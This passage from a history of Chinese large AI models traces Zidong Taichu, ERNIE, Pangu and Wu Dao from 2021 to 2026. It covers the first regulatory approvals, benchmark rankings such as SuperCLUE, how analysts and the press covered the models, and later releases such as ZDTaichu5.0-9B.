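The claim of 100 billion parameters is believable but unconfirmed. CASIA had a partner that had just trained a model twice as large, and a computing centre big enough for the job. Without a report or a downloadable model, there is no way to tell whether the parameters belonged to one dense model, a mixture of experts or several models under one name.

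This uncertainty also affects the claim that Zidong Taichu was the first multimodal model of this size, which Invest in China's *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC* still repeats. Alibaba's M6 reached 100 billion parameters earlier, but it was a mixture of experts, trained on 128 A100s. If Zidong Taichu was dense, CASIA might be able to claim the first dense multimodal model of its size, but it would have to publish the design to support that claim.

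## 2023 onwards: the hundred-models competition and how the four were rated

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Chinese developers competed to build products that people could use. Few people had used the big Chinese models of 2021, but now they could type a question and judge the answer. In September 2026 TMTPost titled the first part of its history, in rough translation, "the models kept growing, but nobody knew what they should become". ChatGPT was an obvious answer. OpenAI did not offer it in China, so local developers had the home market largely to themselves.

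The Chinese press called the rush that followed the "hundred-models war". TMTPost's *中国大模型简史03* dates its start to spring 2023. By the end of that August, Chinese developers had launched almost 80 language models with more than a billion parameters, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs*. In July 2025, China had 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The two counts probably use different definitions, and the later one presumably includes many small and specialised models.

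### How the four projects responded

Baidu announced its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in February 2023 and opened it to invited users on 16 March, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, expected a full public release to bring in a lot of feedback that would help the company improve the model faster. Baidu also sold access to businesses through its cloud service.

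Huawei concentrated on industry. Yang (2023), in *12 Leading Chinese Companies in the AI Large Model Sector*, describes Pangu as three layers. The bottom layer consisted of five general models, for language, vision, multimodal data, scientific computing and graphs (data about how things are connected). Huawei adapted these into models for industries such as finance, mining and electricity, and then into tools for single jobs, such as forecasting typhoons or finding faults in power lines from drone pictures.

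In July 2023 Huawei, Shandong Energy Group and Yunding Technology presented one of the industry models, a version of Pangu for 21 coal-mining tasks, including tunnelling, transport, coal washing and the prevention of coal bumps (sudden bursts of coal from mine walls). TechNode's *Huawei's Pangu large language model readies for commercial use in energy* (2023) reported that the partners had tested it in production but were still working to make it usable in real mines. Few people outside these industries would see such a model, however well it worked.

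The Wu Dao researchers turned to smaller models that anyone could download. In 2022 Tsinghua and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a Chinese and English language model with 130 billion parameters. TMTPost reports that its developers also published an account of what went wrong in training, including sudden jumps in the model's error. Zhipu followed it with ChatGLM-6B, an open chat model with 6 billion parameters. BAAI presented Wu Dao 3.0 in June 2023 as a set of open models. Its Aquila language models started at 7 billion parameters, 1/250 the size of the largest Wu Dao 2.0 model. Open release suited BAAI because other people could turn the models into products.

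CASIA kept to its original idea and added more kinds of data. Wang Jinqiao previewed Zidong Taichu 2.0 at a Huawei developer event on 6 May 2023, and Xu Bo launched it in June. Besides text, images and sound, it could take in video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, which are sets of measured points that trace the shape of an object or room. Xu said the additions responded to requests from users of the first version. Factories needed a model that could handle readings of temperature, humidity, pressure and liquid levels, and hospitals had tables of examination results as well as scans.

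At the launch, Xu showed the model telling a story about Beethoven from the *Moonlight Sonata* and navigating a three-dimensional scene. Huawei's MindSpore site also describes medical uses. A neurosurgery robot called MicroNeuro used Zidong Taichu to combine data from its camera and touch sensors during an operation, and Peking Union Medical College Hospital worked with CASIA on diagnosing rare diseases. These uses are more specific than those CASIA advertised in 2021, but the site gives no error rates or numbers of patients.

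Version 3.0 followed on 26 November 2024, at a forum in Wuhan. The announcement on Invest in China mentions advances in algorithms, data processing and training but gives no measurements of them. Hannas and colleagues write that the system "reportedly" supports higher-order logical reasoning.

Of the four, only Baidu had made its main product something an ordinary person might use every day. CASIA and Huawei both aimed at hospitals, factories and public services. A free chatbot held people's attention longer than a demonstration with Beethoven could, because they kept coming back to use it, and this difference affected most of the ratings that followed.

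### The first public approvals

Zidong Taichu was in the first group of models that Chinese regulators approved for public release, late on 30 August 2023. Several companies opened their services within hours. Until then, developers could offer their models only to small groups of testers. Rules that took effect on 15 August required them to assess security, report changes to their algorithms and register their models.

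Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight models:

- from Beijing, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, ByteDance's Yunque, Zhipu's GLM, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu and Baichuan's model of the same name
- from Shanghai, SenseTime's SenseNova, MiniMax's ABAB and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Intern

Other outlets counted eleven. Digitimes' *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* lists Huawei and Tencent in the first group, and Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* gives the same total, again including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huawei and Tencent are both based in Shenzhen, so the longer count probably adds approvals from outside Beijing and Shanghai. If so, Pangu was also in the first group. BAAI was not among the eight, although Zhipu's GLM came partly from the same researchers.

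The first eight models approved for public use were about a tenth of the almost 80 launched by then. Fan (2023) noted in China Daily that six belonged to companies and two to research institutes. Approval was probably the high point of CASIA's public standing beside its better-known competitors. But the regulators were checking safety, procedures and the accuracy of content, so their approval showed that Zidong Taichu was acceptable for public use, not whether it was better than the models still waiting.

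Registration also quickly became less of a distinction. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. It registered another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The register is also not much help in following Zidong Taichu after 2023, because it generally records families of models and leaves out new versions, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains.

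Zidong Taichu 3.0 won a "leading technology" award in 2024 at the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the Chinese government started in 2014. The award shows that CASIA's project still had a good reputation in official circles three years after its launch. Invest in China mentions the award but doesn't say which models Taichu competed against or how the judges compared them, so the award is weak evidence of the model's quality.

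### Scores on shared tests

Tests that put the same questions to many models would be a better guide, but searches for results from four well-known Chinese tests (SuperCLUE, C-Eval, OpenCompass and FlagEval) found no ranking with scores for all four projects. C-Eval consists of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which runs OpenCompass, and BAAI, which runs FlagEval, were also competitors.

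SuperCLUE is the most informative benchmark on ERNIE. A team of university researchers, many from Westlake University in Hangzhou, built it to test how well Chinese and foreign models handle Chinese. The original design in *SuperCLUE* (2023) combined users' votes between pairs of models with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to which answers people preferred, which is a reason for caution about tests like C-Eval.

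In SuperCLUE's ranking of 25 July 2023, ERNIE came just behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and ahead of GPT-3.5 and every other Chinese model, according to Yang. ERNIE had lost that lead by the April 2024 edition, for which the team put 2,194 questions to 32 models on subjects such as coding, logic, role-play and safety. Jeffrey Ding, co-author of the earlier survey of Chinese models, reported in ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo finished more than 4 points ahead of both ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3.

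Four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo also came first, and AI judges can favour answers that resemble their own. However, the researchers checked the verdicts on 100 questions by hand and found the AI judges about 94% reliable on average. The judges' ranking also closely matched that of Chatbot Arena, where large numbers of people vote on answers. The gap to GPT-4 Turbo was therefore probably real, though a lead of 4 points should be treated with caution.

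After reviewing a year of results, the SuperCLUE team saw a first tier of Chinese developers forming that included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Baidu was the only one of the four original builders in the group. Zidong Taichu and Pangu were missing. Neither was mainly a chatbot, and a test of written answers does not measure how well a model reads a scan or plans work in a coal mine.

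A test with pictures should suit Zidong Taichu better. *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 20 Chinese and American models on perception, visual reasoning, judgements of beauty, and safety. GPT-4o and Claude came first and second, and Google's Gemini came fifth. The best Chinese models were MiniMax's Hailuo AI in third place, Step-1V in fourth and Alibaba's Qwen-VL in sixth.

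None of the four projects had a model in the top six in HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts*. ERNIE Bot took part but failed to answer at least five of the prompts, either because they were too sensitive or for unknown reasons, and the researchers warn that this may have lowered its score. Its place therefore depends partly on what Baidu allowed it to discuss, as well as on how well it understood pictures.

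By the middle of the decade, companies that had not competed in 2021 had matched or passed ERNIE on shared tests. There is no comparable result for Zidong Taichu from these years.

### Analysts and the press

Market analysts mostly compared companies, which put CASIA at a disadvantage. Yang's July 2023 list of 12 leading developers, for the research firm EqualOcean, includes Baidu and Huawei but neither CASIA nor BAAI. It also includes Wenge Group, a company that grew out of CASIA and sold a model called YAYi for use in media, finance and government. Wenge's inclusion suggests that CASIA's work could interest a market analyst once a company was selling it, but Zidong Taichu did not yet have its own company.

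Another 2023 survey, KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage*, divides the leading developers into internet and technology giants, computer-vision companies and new start-ups. ERNIE Bot and Pangu fall into the first group. Zidong Taichu came from a state institute, which fits none of the three groups, so the survey would have left it out regardless of its quality.

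Policy analysts could overlook Zidong Taichu too. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes the first eight approvals as "led by Baidu's Ernie Bot". It does not name Zidong Taichu, which was one of the eight, even though MERICS was worried about a problem that CASIA had been working on since 2021. Many Chinese models relied on American software, chips or open models such as Meta's Llama, and MERICS thought developers would struggle to manage with Chinese technology alone.

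Hannas and colleagues took a very different view in their May 2025 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calling Zidong Taichu "China's premium multimodal large generative model". If "premium" means the best, the test results do not support that description. Alibaba and MiniMax had models near the top of the Hong Kong ranking, and Hannas and colleagues give no scores that put Zidong Taichu ahead of them.

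The description makes more sense as a judgement about the state's priorities. Hannas and colleagues were looking for signs of a national plan for artificial general intelligence outside the large companies. Zidong Taichu was the kind of project they wanted to highlight, because it came from a state institute with its own chip partner, a city computing centre and an official goal of general intelligence. Market analysts were asking who would win customers, so they could easily overlook it.

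Later writers have made Zidong Taichu even less visible. TMTPost's account of 2021 covers Wu Dao, Pangu and ERNIE but omits CASIA's model. Its author, who writes as "AI Capital View", is interested in how early bets turned out, now that some companies that raised money in 2023 are going public. The three projects fit that story through their links to Zhipu, Huawei's cloud business and Baidu's chatbot. Zidong Taichu is linked instead to hospitals and public projects, which are harder for outsiders to follow.

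These omissions show that Zidong Taichu was not well known, but they are weak evidence of how well it worked. CASIA could have changed that by entering the model in the tests that analysts and journalists followed. Without such results, writers who wanted to include it had little to rely on beyond the developers' own claims.

### Where the models stood by late 2026

ERNIE was still competing as a general model in May 2026, when Baidu released version 5.1. It ranked first in China and fourth in the world on LMArena's search list, according to DoNews's *百度文心大模型 5.1发布* (2026). Pangu remained a product for industry. Version 5.5, from June 2025, had 718 billion parameters, and Huawei counted more than 500 uses in over 30 industries, according to Verdict. In June 2025, BAAI moved from the Wu Dao name to a series called Wujie, which includes models for robots and for simulating the physical world.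 Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* covers ERNIE 5.1 among current models, treats BAAI's early language model CPM as "a historical starting point", and leaves out Pangu and Zidong Taichu.

The developers of Zidong Taichu had also turned to the physical world, with a much smaller model. On 15 September 2026 they released ZDTaichu5.0-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters and is free for anyone to download. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, reports that it builds on the language model Qwen3.5-9B and the vision model C-RADIOv4-H, but doesn't name their developers, Alibaba and Nvidia. The project's 2021 base, by contrast, was all Chinese. The new model's listed inputs are text, images and video, but not sound, which once set the project apart. By then it was normal to build on other developers' models, and at least three other developers in Zhao's report had done so.

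By the developers' account, ZDTaichu5.0-9B came first in its size class on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding, such as working out where an object is after the camera has moved. *物理AI拐点已至* (Tian, 2026) reports that it scored 78.27 on one of them, MindCube-tiny, 20.67 points more than Qwen3.5-9B. The new vision model may account for some of this large gain over Qwen3.5-9B, the model it started from. The size class covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised spatial model of the same size could still do better. Outsiders can test ZDTaichu5.0-9B for themselves, unlike the 100-billion-parameter model of 2021.
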